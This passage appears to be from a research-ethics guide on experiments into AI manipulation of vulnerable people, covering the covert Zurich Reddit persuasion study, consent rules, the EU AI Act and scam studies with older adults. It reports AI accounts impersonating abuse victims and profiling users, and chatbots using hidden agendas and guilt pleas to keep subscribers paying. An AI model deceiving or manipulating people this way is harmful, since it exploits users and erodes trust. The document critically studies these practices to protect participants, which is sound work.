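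*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that their accounts commented on 1,061 posts from November 2024 to March 2025. They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. A generic version received only the post, and a second version had learned from comments that had earned deltas. A personalised version also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Software drafted 16 replies to each post and selected one, which a researcher reviewed to make sure it wasn't harmful.

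The personalised version earned a delta for 18% of its comments, the generic version for 17% and the version trained on the forum's style for 9%. Human commenters earned one for about 3% of theirs.

To win these arguments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, in *META*). One comment described, in the first person, being abused at 15. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the researchers told critics that none of their comments "advocate for harmful positions". Yet The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* lists a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Either the review missed that comment or the researchers did not consider its position harmful.

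The researchers gave two reasons for keeping the experiment secret. In their summary, they argued that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, so nobody could tell whether the results held in ordinary life. They also told the moderators that revealing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and apologised, but said the importance of the subject justified breaking it.

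The researchers informed the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, that people hadn't come to the forum to be experimented on, and that a gap in the literature did not justify the experiment. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. They also objected that the ethics committee had considered arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

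Outside researchers added that the harm went beyond the people who received replies. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). 404 Media also published the instructions for the model that profiled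 users, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. It called the risks minimal and at first said suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish. They apologised to the forum and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

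The experiment was realistic, but its evidence was weaker than the headline figures suggest. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted, and nobody knows whether the AI's replies contributed to the deletions. They randomised posts among versions of the AI but not between AI and human commenters, so the AI's sixfold advantage over humans doesn't come from a randomised comparison. A delta is also a public courtesy in a forum for people who have asked to be persuaded, so it is weak evidence of how AI would influence a lonely person deciding whether to keep paying for a companion.

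### Why nobody can protect participants in a covert experiment

Researchers screen participants by asking them questions, which reveals that there is a study. The Zurich team could only guess at who its participants were. Its profiling instructions listed age bands starting at 18, with "unknown" as the only alternative, so the model could not report that a poster was probably a child. The team also did not ask the model whether the poster seemed to be in crisis.

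Monitoring fails for a similar reason. A team can read public replies, but it can't detect the distress of someone who reads a false story of abuse and closes the page without replying. That person can't withdraw either, because they don't know they are in an experiment.

After the experiment, the researchers could have messaged each account they had replied to. But they could not have checked whether the owner had read the message, understood it or needed help, and they had no list of the people who had only read the thread. Most people had to learn of the experiment from the moderators' announcement or the news. To debrief people individually, a team must know who was exposed and be able to talk to them.

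Researchers also learn less about vulnerability from a covert experiment. If they can't ask participants about loneliness, they can't tell whether lonely people were easier to persuade. The Zurich researchers accepted the ethical problems of a realistic setting but still learned nothing about the people who might most need protection.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst gives conditions for studying people without their consent. The risk must be minimal, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must then inform people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the Reddit moderators' permission, as with research in a school. She thinks the invented trauma histories probably meant the study was no longer low-risk,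 though she admits she might not have foreseen them if she had been on the committee.

The Zurich study also fails Hurst's test on alternative methods, at least for its main question. People can consent to being in a study without being told whether a particular message comes from an AI. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants gave informed consent without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The Zurich team could have used that method, but it would have lost the natural setting. The method's suitability depends on how much that loss would have distorted the answer.

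### Whether protection spoils the results

Experiments that protect participants differ from ordinary use in at least four ways. Participants know they are in a study, their choices often have invented stakes, the most vulnerable people may be missing, and the exposure is usually short. The argument for covert experiments combines these into a single claim that protection makes people behave unnaturally, but the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

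Knowing about the study matters most when people also know what the AI is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying they were dealing with AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

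A team can therefore tell participants that they will talk to an AI, since this changes the result little, but it may underestimate the effect by half if it reveals the AI's aim. Revealing the aim in a consent form would probably reduce the measured effect by less, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the instructions immediately before the chat. Vaguer warnings seem to matter less. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants changed their minds even though the consent form had said that some information might be inaccurate.

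Researchers can also withhold the aim until afterwards. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew that they would talk to a chatbot that imitated human behaviour, but learned about its conversational strategies only in interviews at the end, when they could withdraw their data. None of these experiments isolates the effect of knowing that one is in a study. That knowledge could make people guarded, so that manipulation looks less effective than it is, or attentive and eager to please, so that it looks more effective.

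The bias from invented stakes is harder to predict. People may take less care over imaginary money, which would exaggerate how easily an AI can lead them into a bad purchase. But participants have no real attachment in an imaginary relationship, so the same study could underestimate how well an appeal to guilt works on a devoted user. The farewell experiments are only a rough guide, because the imagined and live versions measured different outcomes. A cleaner test would randomly assign participants to make the same choice with either real or imaginary money.

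Screening makes the average effect look too small if it removes the people who are easiest to manipulate, but it doesn't bias the result for those who remain. Screening by diagnosis may also miss the people it is aimed at. When Kim and colleagues controlled for mental health diagnoses, preferring the affectionate chatbot was still linked to poorer relationships and more anxiety. Dropout can skew the sample in the same way. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants between surveys, and if the unhappiest users were the most likely to drop out, the remaining sample looks healthier than the original one.

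Short exposure can exaggerate the effect, and it is the difference from everyday use that researchers have measured best. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about basic income. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

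Part of the gap arose because many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. If it had no effect on those people, the effect on the 60% who did encounter it was about

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations,

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant usually mentioned basic income only in passing, and most of those it reached had few such conversations. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that subtly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and by 0.101 three weeks later. Getting people to talk about the subject seems to have mattered more than the number of weeks they spent with the assistant.

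A short study would not necessarily exaggerate the effect of a plea against cancelling. A chatbot needs an opening in the conversation to make a political argument, but it can make the plea to everyone who tries to cancel through it, at the moment the plea is meant to work. The plea might also work better on users who have grown attached to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot's hint that it had more to say worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but they didn't run this test with the plea that appeals to guilt, and 15 minutes is too short to build much of a relationship.

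Protecting participants can distort a result, but researchers can often estimate the distortion or design around it. The participants in Velez and colleagues' study had signed up for it, yet they still discussed their everyday topics with the assistant for months without knowing its aim. A covert experiment would have been slightly more realistic, because participants wouldn't have known they were being studied, but it would have ruled out screening, monitoring and debriefing.

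### Making a study more realistic without adding manipulation

A team can make the exposure realistic by studying people who already face manipulation and testing a way to reduce it. For example, it could recruit 300 lonely adults who pay for a companion app and have decided to cancel. It would give half of them a direct cancellation link that avoids the chatbot, leave the other half to cancel in the usual way, and check after a month who was still paying. These participants have real money at stake and may have used their chatbot for a year, and the team doesn't have to write a manipulative script.

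The comparison would combine the effect of avoiding the plea with the effect of an easier cancellation process. To separate these effects, the team could give a third group a link with as many steps as the usual process but no plea. It should also give the direct link to everyone at the end, and immediately to anyone who asks for help, so that it doesn't let people keep losing money just to collect data.

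The same design could test a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved persuasion without making people significantly angrier, but they suspect its effect may fade as users get used to it. Testing the warning with existing subscribers could show whether it does. The warning might also hurt a lonely person by revealing that her AI friend's sadness is part of a sales strategy, so the team should try it on a few people first.

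To find out whether heavy use of a companion is itself harmful, researchers could ask a random half of existing users to cut down for a month. This would address the question of cause and effect that Zhang and colleagues' surveys leave open. The difficulty is that many people won't manage it. If only half of them cut down, and the request does nothing to the others, the average difference between the groups is half the effect on those who did. With 150 people in each group, the smallest difference that the team would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

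2.8 × √(2/150) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations,

so cutting down would have to change well-being by about 0.65 standard deviations among the people who managed it. That is a large effect, and a serious study would need many more than 300 participants.

Using the app less also carries risks. Some people may lose their main source of comfort. They may also face more manipulation if they end conversations more often, because the app can try to manipulate them each time they say goodbye. The team could advise participants to close the app without saying goodbye, and let them return to their usual habits at any time.

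Some questions still require the team to deliver the plea, such as when a regulator wants to know how much that particular message matters. The team can then put real money at stake but make any loss temporary. It could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot, to avoid creating a new attachment, and give each of them a paid month of an extra feature. Participants could cancel the feature and keep the money, or let it continue. After the debriefing, everyone would receive the full amount regardless of their choice. Nobody would end up poorer, though the chatbot would still have tried to make them feel guilty.

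## Getting ethics approval and permission to deceive

An ethics board has to approve the experiment, including the plan to hide the chatbot's aim, before the team can let the chatbot plead with participants. Boards in the United States work under the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. The version that HHS had in force in June 2026 covers research that one of these agencies conducts, supports or regulates. A company that pays for its own experiment may therefore fall outside the rule, though many universities hold all their research to similar standards.

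The board first decides whether the study is exempt. If it isn't, the board judges how risky the study is, what extra protection the participants need and how much the team may leave out of the consent form.

### Whether the study is exempt

Manipulation researchers are most likely to be tempted by the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". It covers only adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS's examples are very mild, such as playing an online game or deciding how to split a small sum of cash with someone else.

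If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only to authorised deception. Researchers must tell participants beforehand that they will be unaware of these things or misled about them, and participants must agree to this. The researchers must also either record nothing that identifies people, show that a leak would do no damage, or have a board review their privacy safeguards. Lonely people may tell a chatbot a lot about their families, so a study that kept identifiable chat logs would probably need that review.

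In 2017 an advisory committee to HHS approved guidance on how to apply the exemption. Under the guidance, "brief" means a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Playing music every night for two weeks in nursing home patients' rooms would not qualify, even though the committee considered it benign.

Another of the committee's examples is closer to the invented study. College students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team, posing as a possible date, always rejects them. The students agree to take part and know that the researchers are holding something back, so the deception is authorised. The committee still would not exempt this study, because the study aims to make people feel rejected and many would feel shame or humiliation, both at the time and when they learned the truth. The chatbot's plea similarly aims to make people feel guilty, so a board that follows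 this guidance should refuse to exempt the study of the 300 lonely adults, even if each has only one conversation.

The guidance is less clear about smaller lies. The committee would exempt one study in which business students try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution, and it doesn't mention any warning about deception. Perhaps it thought that a trick within a task was different from deception about what the research is for. A team would be wrong to stretch that distinction to cover a chatbot that invents a price rise, since the study is meant to find out whether such tricks work.

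The type of data can also rule out the exemption. Researchers using it may collect only spoken or written responses and audio or video recordings, so the committee excludes studies that take step counts from a fitness tracker. By the same reasoning, a team that checked a company's billing records to see who was still paying would probably need a fuller review.

HHS is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would expand the exemptions for some low-risk research. Unless the revision also drops the requirement that an intervention be harmless, a study designed to make participants feel guilty should still go to a review board.

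### Minimal risk and the full board

A study that isn't exempt can still get a quick review if it involves no more than minimal risk and is of a type on an official list. One or more experienced reviewers can then approve it without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it. A full board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. Approval by the full board requires a majority of the members present.

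One short plea about a cheap subscription, with the money refunded, is probably minimal risk for most adults. The board has less reason to be confident about people who have relied on a companion chatbot for months, because hardly anyone has studied them. It shouldn't take this lack of evidence to mean that the risk is ordinary. Companies make such pleas all the time, but that doesn't make the risk ordinary either, since a lonely subscriber who had no plans to cancel would never have heard one without the study. The full board should therefore review the study at a meeting. It can invite outside experts, who advise but don't vote, and it would be sensible to include someone who works with isolated people.

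The board also has to find that the design is sound, that it exposes nobody to unnecessary risk, and that the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. But HHS tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as research risks. A board can therefore credit the study for evidence that would help a regulator, but it isn't supposed to refuse the study because a company might use the results to write a better plea. The team and its funder have to consider that danger themselves, as part of the necessity test.

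Approval covers only the plan that the board has seen. The Common Rule requires researchers to get approval before changing that plan, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger to participants. If the rule had applied to the Zurich team, the team would have needed approval before switching to personalised arguments.

### Extra safeguards against undue influence

When some or all participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must include additional safeguards. The rule's examples are children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. Lonely people are not listed, but the rule introduces its examples with "such as", so a board can add them. It has good reason to add them here, because the team chose these participants on the theory that they might find a chatbot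 hard to refuse.

The rule leaves the choice of safeguards to the board. In this study, a person rather than the chatbot should explain the research and ask for consent, so that nobody agrees just to please the chatbot. Participants also need a way to leave the study outside the chat. A chatbot instructed to stop people cancelling a subscription might also try to talk them out of leaving the study, and the team would then be using manipulation to keep its participants.

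### When a board may alter consent

Ordinarily, a consent form must explain the purposes of the research, the procedures and any foreseeable risks or discomforts. A board can alter consent, which lets researchers leave some of this out, or waive it, which lets them go ahead without asking. In either case it must find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it otherwise;
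- they could not practicably do it without identifiable information, if they plan to use any;
- the alteration or waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare; and
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

If the board decides that the invented study involves more than minimal risk, it can't let the team leave out the study's purpose. The team would need a consent form that described the study in general but true terms. In it, they could tell participants that the study is about how chatbots influence decisions about money, that the researchers will mislead them about one part of it and explain afterwards, and that the conversation may make them feel guilty or upset. This form gives participants the main facts they need to refuse, though a strict board might want a fuller account of the purpose.

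The rule also requires that participants receive the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, even when a board alters consent. The board can set that requirement aside only by waiving consent altogether. Read literally, the rule oddly makes it easier to tell participants nothing than to give them a form that omits something important. Most people would want to know that a study might deliberately upset them, so a form that hides this is hard to defend under the rule, while authorised deception fits it fairly well.

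### Approval in Britain and Canada

Britain has no single equivalent of the Common Rule. University committees review most behavioural research under their own policies and those of funders, while studies of National Health Service patients generally go to a health service committee. The British Psychological Society's code of research ethics treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to object or feel discomfort or anger when they learn of it. This is a good test for manipulation research because the team must imagine the debriefing before the study starts. For example, a woman may well be angry to learn that her chatbot friend was following a script to keep her paying.

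Canada's national policy, which binds institutions funded by the three federal research agencies, is closer to the American rule because it also limits departures from normal consent to minimal-risk research. Researchers must also define exactly how they want to change the consent process and describe their plans for debriefing.

### What the EU AI Act means for an experiment

A team working in Europe also has to consider the EU's AI Act, which has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to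 age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Both bans apply whether the distortion is intended or only an effect, so a team can breach them even if it means well.

The invented chatbot clearly uses a manipulative technique. Loneliness may not count as a "specific social situation", since the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Significant harm is unlikely if participants get their money back and the team deals with any distress quickly. It would be more likely in an experiment that let people lose their savings or drove someone in crisis further from help.

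Much research falls outside the Act anyway. It doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

A university team that builds its own chatbot for the experiment can therefore make a good case that the Act doesn't apply. The case is slightly weaker if the chatbot runs on a commercial model, which wasn't developed only for research, though the team still built the system that participants use. If the team instead persuades a company to add the plea to an app with paying customers, the exemption probably doesn't apply, because the app exists to make money. The bans would then apply in full, even if the company called the change an experiment. An exempt study must still comply with data protection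 law and recognised ethical standards, so the team still has to go to the ethics board.

### How unevenly researchers get reviewed

Similar experiments go through very different kinds of review. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ruled that the manipulation experiment in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) was exempt. In the experiment, 150 adults planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that followed a partly manipulative script. The chatbot flattered them, favoured particular brands and claimed to have human memories. Participants who received no warnings followed its manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time, and half chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

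Nobody had to pay for the hotel and the session lasted less than an hour, so the exemption may be reasonable for most adults. But the script also encouraged people to indulge in high-calorie food because they were on holiday. That might harm someone with an eating disorder, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues list exclusions only for language and technical problems, not for health.

Other teams had a fuller review. An institutional review board approved the hidden-incentive experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. The ethics committee of an AI research institute approved the experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) on how AI sways moral decisions. The 165 participants in that experiment had no history of psychiatric disorders.

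Akbulut and colleagues sought ethics approval for their nine experiments with 10,101 people from Google DeepMind's own committee, which independent academics chair. Independent chairs reduce the conflict of interest, but the committee still belongs to the company whose research it reviews. Vulnerable participants have more reason than others to want a board with no connection to the company.

Some researchers have no access to an ethics board. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports that the study had neither a review nor an exemption ruling for this reason. Its 113 participants approved or blocked the actions of a simulated AI assistant that had no access to real accounts, so the danger was small. Lacking both would be unacceptable in a study of lonely people. Independent researchers in the United States can pay a commercial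 board for a review, and they should do so before exposing vulnerable people to manipulation.

Poor reporting makes it harder to tell how often studies get ethics approval. The ethics statement of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a deception study with 50 participants, calls the risk minimal but doesn't name a review board. Among the papers from 2021 to 2023 that McKee examined from two conferences, only 25.8% reported an ethics review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported paying participants. Reviews were reported in 53.6% of the NeurIPS papers and 9.9% of the AAAI papers. These figures come from a language model's reading of the papers, and some teams may have had approval without mentioning it. Because the figures describe reporting habits from several years ago, they shouldn't be used to estimate how many researchers skip review today.

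Because ethics review varies so much, the word "exempt" or "approved" in a paper is weak evidence that a study was safe for vulnerable people. Readers can learn more by checking whom the researchers recruited, what they told participants, and whether the board knew that some of them might be vulnerable.

### Four levels of disclosure

Researchers can tell participants everything, nothing or something in between. The table shows what the invented team might tell its 300 participants under each approach.

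| Approach | What participants would hear beforehand |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The chatbot will try to stop you cancelling, partly by making you feel guilty |
| Authorised deception | You will talk to a chatbot about a subscription, we will mislead you about part of the study, and the conversation may upset you |
| Concealed purpose | We are studying how people use chatbots to make decisions |
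| No study-specific consent | Nothing about this experiment |

In both authorised deception and concealed purpose, the team hides the chatbot's aim. But with authorised deception, participants know that the team is hiding something, so people who dislike being misled can decline. Sabour and colleagues concealed their purpose by describing their manipulation experiment as a study of personalised AI help. *The Hidden Puppet Master* calls its method authorised deception because the researchers didn't reveal the AI's incentives during the conversation. That label fits only if participants agreed in advance to being misled. A vague warning may not be enough, because someone who hears only that a few details are missing may not realise that the AI will be working against them.

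People who haven't consented to a particular experiment may still have consented to some research, for example by joining a long-running project years earlier and agreeing to let researchers use their data. But they have had no chance to refuse the experiment itself.

### Three scam studies with older people

Fraud researchers have already tested several of these approaches on older people. They send messages or make calls that imitate a scam and record who responds, without taking any money.

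Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to test scam emails on 108 volunteers from a retirement community and a computer club for older people. The volunteers agreed to receive several emails for "a behavioral study on emails", and a Harvard committee approved the plan. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page explaining that the email was part of the study. The concealment was fairly mild, since the volunteers knew that emails were coming.

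*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024), a University of Florida study, involved more concealment. The researchers told 182 adults that the study was about how well people understand themselves and others. While the participants filled in questionnaires at home for a month, the researchers secretly sent each of them 60 fake scam emails. The researchers left the emails out of the consent form because people who expected them would have behaved differently.

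Researchers at Rush University did not ask for new consent. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) contacted 644 people from an existing study of ageing. The participants received letters, emails if they had an email address on file, and phone calls from someone claiming to work for a government agency that did not exist. The caller told them about suspicious activity on a file connected to their benefits. An ethics board approved the experiment.

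| | Harvard and Reuters | Florida | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 108 older volunteers | 182 adults aged 18 to 90 (average 46.5) | 644 adults (average age 85.6) |
| Cognition | Not reported | Normal on a screening test for those over 55 | 12.7% had dementia |
| Consent | To receive emails for a behavioural study | To a study with a different stated purpose | To earlier research only |
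| Contact | Several emails | 60 emails in 30 days | Letters, emails and two attempted phone calls |
| Main result | About 11% clicked | Score from 0 to 3 | 16.4% taken in |

The table's percentages for the Rush and Harvard scams measure different things, so they don't show that the Rush scam was about one and a half times as effective. The Harvard figure counts people who clicked on a link. In the Rush study, Yu and colleagues counted people as taken in if they talked to the caller without suspicion, confirmed that they had not changed their details, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. About 12% of all participants in the Rush study shared personal information, and close to 5% gave those digits.

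The Rush percentage also depends heavily on who is in the denominator. Only 203 of the 644 people answered a call or rang the number in the letter, and the scam took in 106 of them. The rate is therefore

106 ÷ 644 ≈ 16.4% of everyone contacted, or
106 ÷ 203 ≈ 52.2% of those who spoke to the fake agency.

The lower figure is a better guide to how many people a criminal with a list of phone numbers could deceive, and the higher one to how well older people resist once they are on the phone. However, people who answer unknown callers may be more trusting than those who don't.

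The number of attempts would distort a comparison even if all three teams had counted clicks. Suppose that each email has a 2% chance of fooling a particular person, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of fooling that person at least once is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% after 5 emails, and
1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70% after 60 emails.

Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn and some always ignore unfamiliar emails, but 60 attempts still give a scam many more chances to succeed. Instead of summarising their results as a click rate, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues gave each participant one point for each of three actions they took at least once: opening an email, clicking on a link and entering information. Their participants also included young adults, and they used the scores to find out who was more susceptible. In their model, each additional year of age multiplied the odds of a higher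 score by about e^0.027 ≈ 1.027. A 40-year difference would therefore roughly triple the odds, although the uncertainty ranges from about 1.5 to 6 times.

Differences in consent also affect the rates. The Harvard volunteers may have been more careful because they expected emails from researchers, or less careful because they assumed those emails were safe. The people in the Rush experiment had not volunteered. There were only 108 Harvard volunteers, so the 11% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. None of these studies can isolate the effect of consent, because the scams and the participants also differed.

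The Rush results do provide rare evidence about vulnerable people. Among those who spoke to the fake agency, the scam took in 15 of the 19 people with dementia (79%) and 91 of the 184 without it (49%). The first group is very small, but the second is large enough to show that older people without dementia can also be easy to deceive. Average loneliness scores hardly differed between those taken in, those who were suspicious and those who never answered. This counts slightly against the invented team's theory that lonely people are easier to manipulate, though a call from an unknown official is very different from a plea from a chatbot that someone considers a friend.

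Yu and colleagues explain that they sought no additional consent because the experiment was deceptive. Deception alone doesn't justify a waiver under the Common Rule, since a board would also have to find that the experiment involved minimal risk and did not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Those findings are difficult to accept for the 82 participants with dementia, some of whom may have worried about their benefits long after the call. Covid also disrupted the planned debriefing, which was still under way when the results appeared almost two years later.

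### Whether deception harms participants

The evidence about ordinary participants is fairly reassuring. After the Florida researchers revealed the fake emails, they offered everyone the chance to withdraw their data, and nobody did. *Aligning to Illusions* showed people an answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and none of the 50 participants asked to withdraw their data after the debriefing.

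If none of n participants withdraws their data, the true withdrawal rate could reasonably be as high as about 3/n, which is 6% for the 50 participants and 1.6% for the 182 in Florida. But leaving data in a study is a poor measure of how participants feel about it. Someone can feel humiliated and still let the researchers use her answers, especially after receiving up to $430 for taking part, as people in Florida could.

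In a 1983 survey of 464 psychology students, Stephen Smith and Deborah Richardson found that students who had been deceived in experiments rated their experience more positively than those who hadn't. This doesn't mean that people enjoy being deceived, since deceptive experiments may be more interesting than honest questionnaires. But it does suggest that most students get over the deception easily after a good debriefing.

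Deception may do more damage to later research. The economists Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter deceived some participants in a laboratory game, told them about it, and invited everyone back a few weeks later. They reported in 2008 that the deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how people behaved in the new games. Researchers who draw repeatedly on the same small group therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to be honest. A team may be able to reach isolated people through only a few organisations, and one bad experience could make all of them reluctant to help again.

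People seem to object most when they never agreed to take part in research. The Zurich experiment caused far more anger than the Florida one, although both withheld information from their participants. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had not joined a study, received no payment and mostly learned the truth from someone other than the researchers. Because the two experiments differed in so many ways, we can't tell from comparing them which difference caused the anger.

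None of this evidence shows how lonely, distressed or cognitively impaired people react to being deceived. In its first stage, the invented team could randomly give robust adults either a form that conceals the study's purpose or one that authorises deception, then compare how many people sign up, how well the plea works and whether participants would join another study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who would refuse, the team would need about 200 people per group, far more than the 60 it planned for that stage. A smaller study could still show whether the warning drives most people away.

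### Matching the deception to the participants

Authorised deception is the best choice for the 300 lonely adults. Most of them can understand a warning that the researchers will mislead them, and those who would be badly hurt by a false friend can decline to take part. The warning also makes the debriefing less of a shock, because participants already know that part of the study was false. The measured effect may shrink a little if participants become suspicious. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants became much harder to persuade when they read the chatbot's instructions, and authorised deception doesn't require the team to reveal those.

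The same approach can work for mildly distressed people, provided there is a firm limit on what researchers may lie about. Researchers must tell participants that the study is not treatment, and the chatbot must not offer help it can't give. Otherwise, someone looking for relief may sign up because of the false offer. Someone in acute distress may be unable to take in a warning, so the team should wait until they are less distressed rather than hide more from them.

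Full disclosure is usually better for people with cognitive impairment, because deceiving them is unsafe if they may forget the later correction. Researchers can openly ask them to pick out manipulative messages instead of secretly sending them some, though the results are less realistic. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also gave their participants an open test, in which people knew that some of the emails were scams and rated how suspicious each one looked. Those who did badly on it were more susceptible to the secret emails, but the correlation was only −0.21, so the test accounted for about 4% of the variation in how people responded at home (0.21² ≈ 0.04). The researchers describe the test as ecologically valid, which seems too generous given how poorly it predicts who will fall for a scam. It is still a safe way to study how people recognise scams.

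Full disclosure also suits most studies of children, which don't qualify for the exemption for benign interventions. Kim and colleagues learned a good deal by having adolescents read chatbot conversations, without tricking them. If a question requires deception, researchers should tell the parents exactly what the deception will be, and should at least tell the young person that part of the study isn't what it seems.

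Researchers should conceal an experiment's purpose only when the experiment is mild and the participants are robust adults, and they shouldn't run manipulation experiments on vulnerable people without study-specific consent. The Rush experiment is the best argument against this second restriction, because it produced realistic evidence about people in their eighties that surveys had missed. But the researchers saw their participants every year for a clinical evaluation. At one of these visits, they could have asked for permission to test the person's response to a scam sometime in the next year, without saying when or how. Some people would have refused, and anyone who found the idea frightening could have done so. Others might have been more careful on the phone for a few weeks, but most would probably have stopped thinking about it by the time the call came.

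## Recruiting and screening participants

Unlike the Rush researchers, the hypothetical team has no existing group of participants. It has to find 300 lonely adults, check that they are lonely, and turn away anyone the plea might seriously hurt. Where the team recruits also determines who is nearby if a participant becomes distressed.

### Where to find vulnerable participants

| Route | Mainly reaches | Often misses | Help nearby | Pressure to say yes |
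|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-work platforms | Adults who do paid tasks online | People who are offline or too unwell for the tasks | Almost none | Money |
| Clinics | People in treatment | People who have never sought help | Clinicians | Fear of displeasing a clinician |
| Patient registries | Diagnosed people who agreed to hear about research | Undiagnosed people | Depends on links with their doctors | Loyalty to the registry, usually mild |
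| Schools | Pupils whose parents agree | Absent pupils and children of worried parents | Teachers and counsellors | Teachers and classmates |
| Care homes | Frail older people, many with dementia | Frail people living alone | Care staff | Dependence on staff |
| Community organisations | Members and people they visit | The most isolated people | Familiar faces, but few clinicians | Loyalty to the organisation |

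Crowd-work platforms are the easiest way to recruit vulnerable participants. On CloudResearch's Connect, researchers can ask for people with a particular score on a depression or anxiety questionnaire, so a team could recruit depressed adults without speaking to them. However, the University of Winnipeg's *Research Using Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2022) and guidance from York University (2023) recommend the platforms mainly for minimal-risk research, and Winnipeg expects a strong justification for recruiting vulnerable people there. One good reason for caution is that researchers know participants only by an ID number, as Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers* explains, so they can't phone someone who seems to be in danger.

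Clinics have help on site, but a patient may worry that refusing to take part will annoy the doctor who treats her. For studies of suicidal patients, the University of Kentucky's *Suicide Ideation or Behavior Among Research Participants* recommends that researchers from outside the treatment team do the recruiting. A letter from a registry is easier to ignore than a request from a doctor, but registries are organised by diagnosis, so they are less useful for finding people who are lonely but have no diagnosis.

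Requiring parental consent in schools can exclude the pupils researchers most want to study. *Adolescents' reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* reports a survey of self-injury and distress that required active consent from both parent and child and had a low response rate. Comments from parents and teachers suggested that parents who were worried about their child's mental health were reluctant to agree. The paper therefore warns that its main reassuring result, that most pupils enjoyed the questionnaire and weren't upset, may partly reflect which pupils were missing.

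Care home residents depend on staff for meals and washing, so a request to take part is hard to refuse when it comes through staff. The manager may also choose which residents the researchers meet. Someone from outside the home should ask each resident in private. Community organisations, such as churches and befriending charities, put less pressure on people, but very isolated people are unlikely to belong to one.

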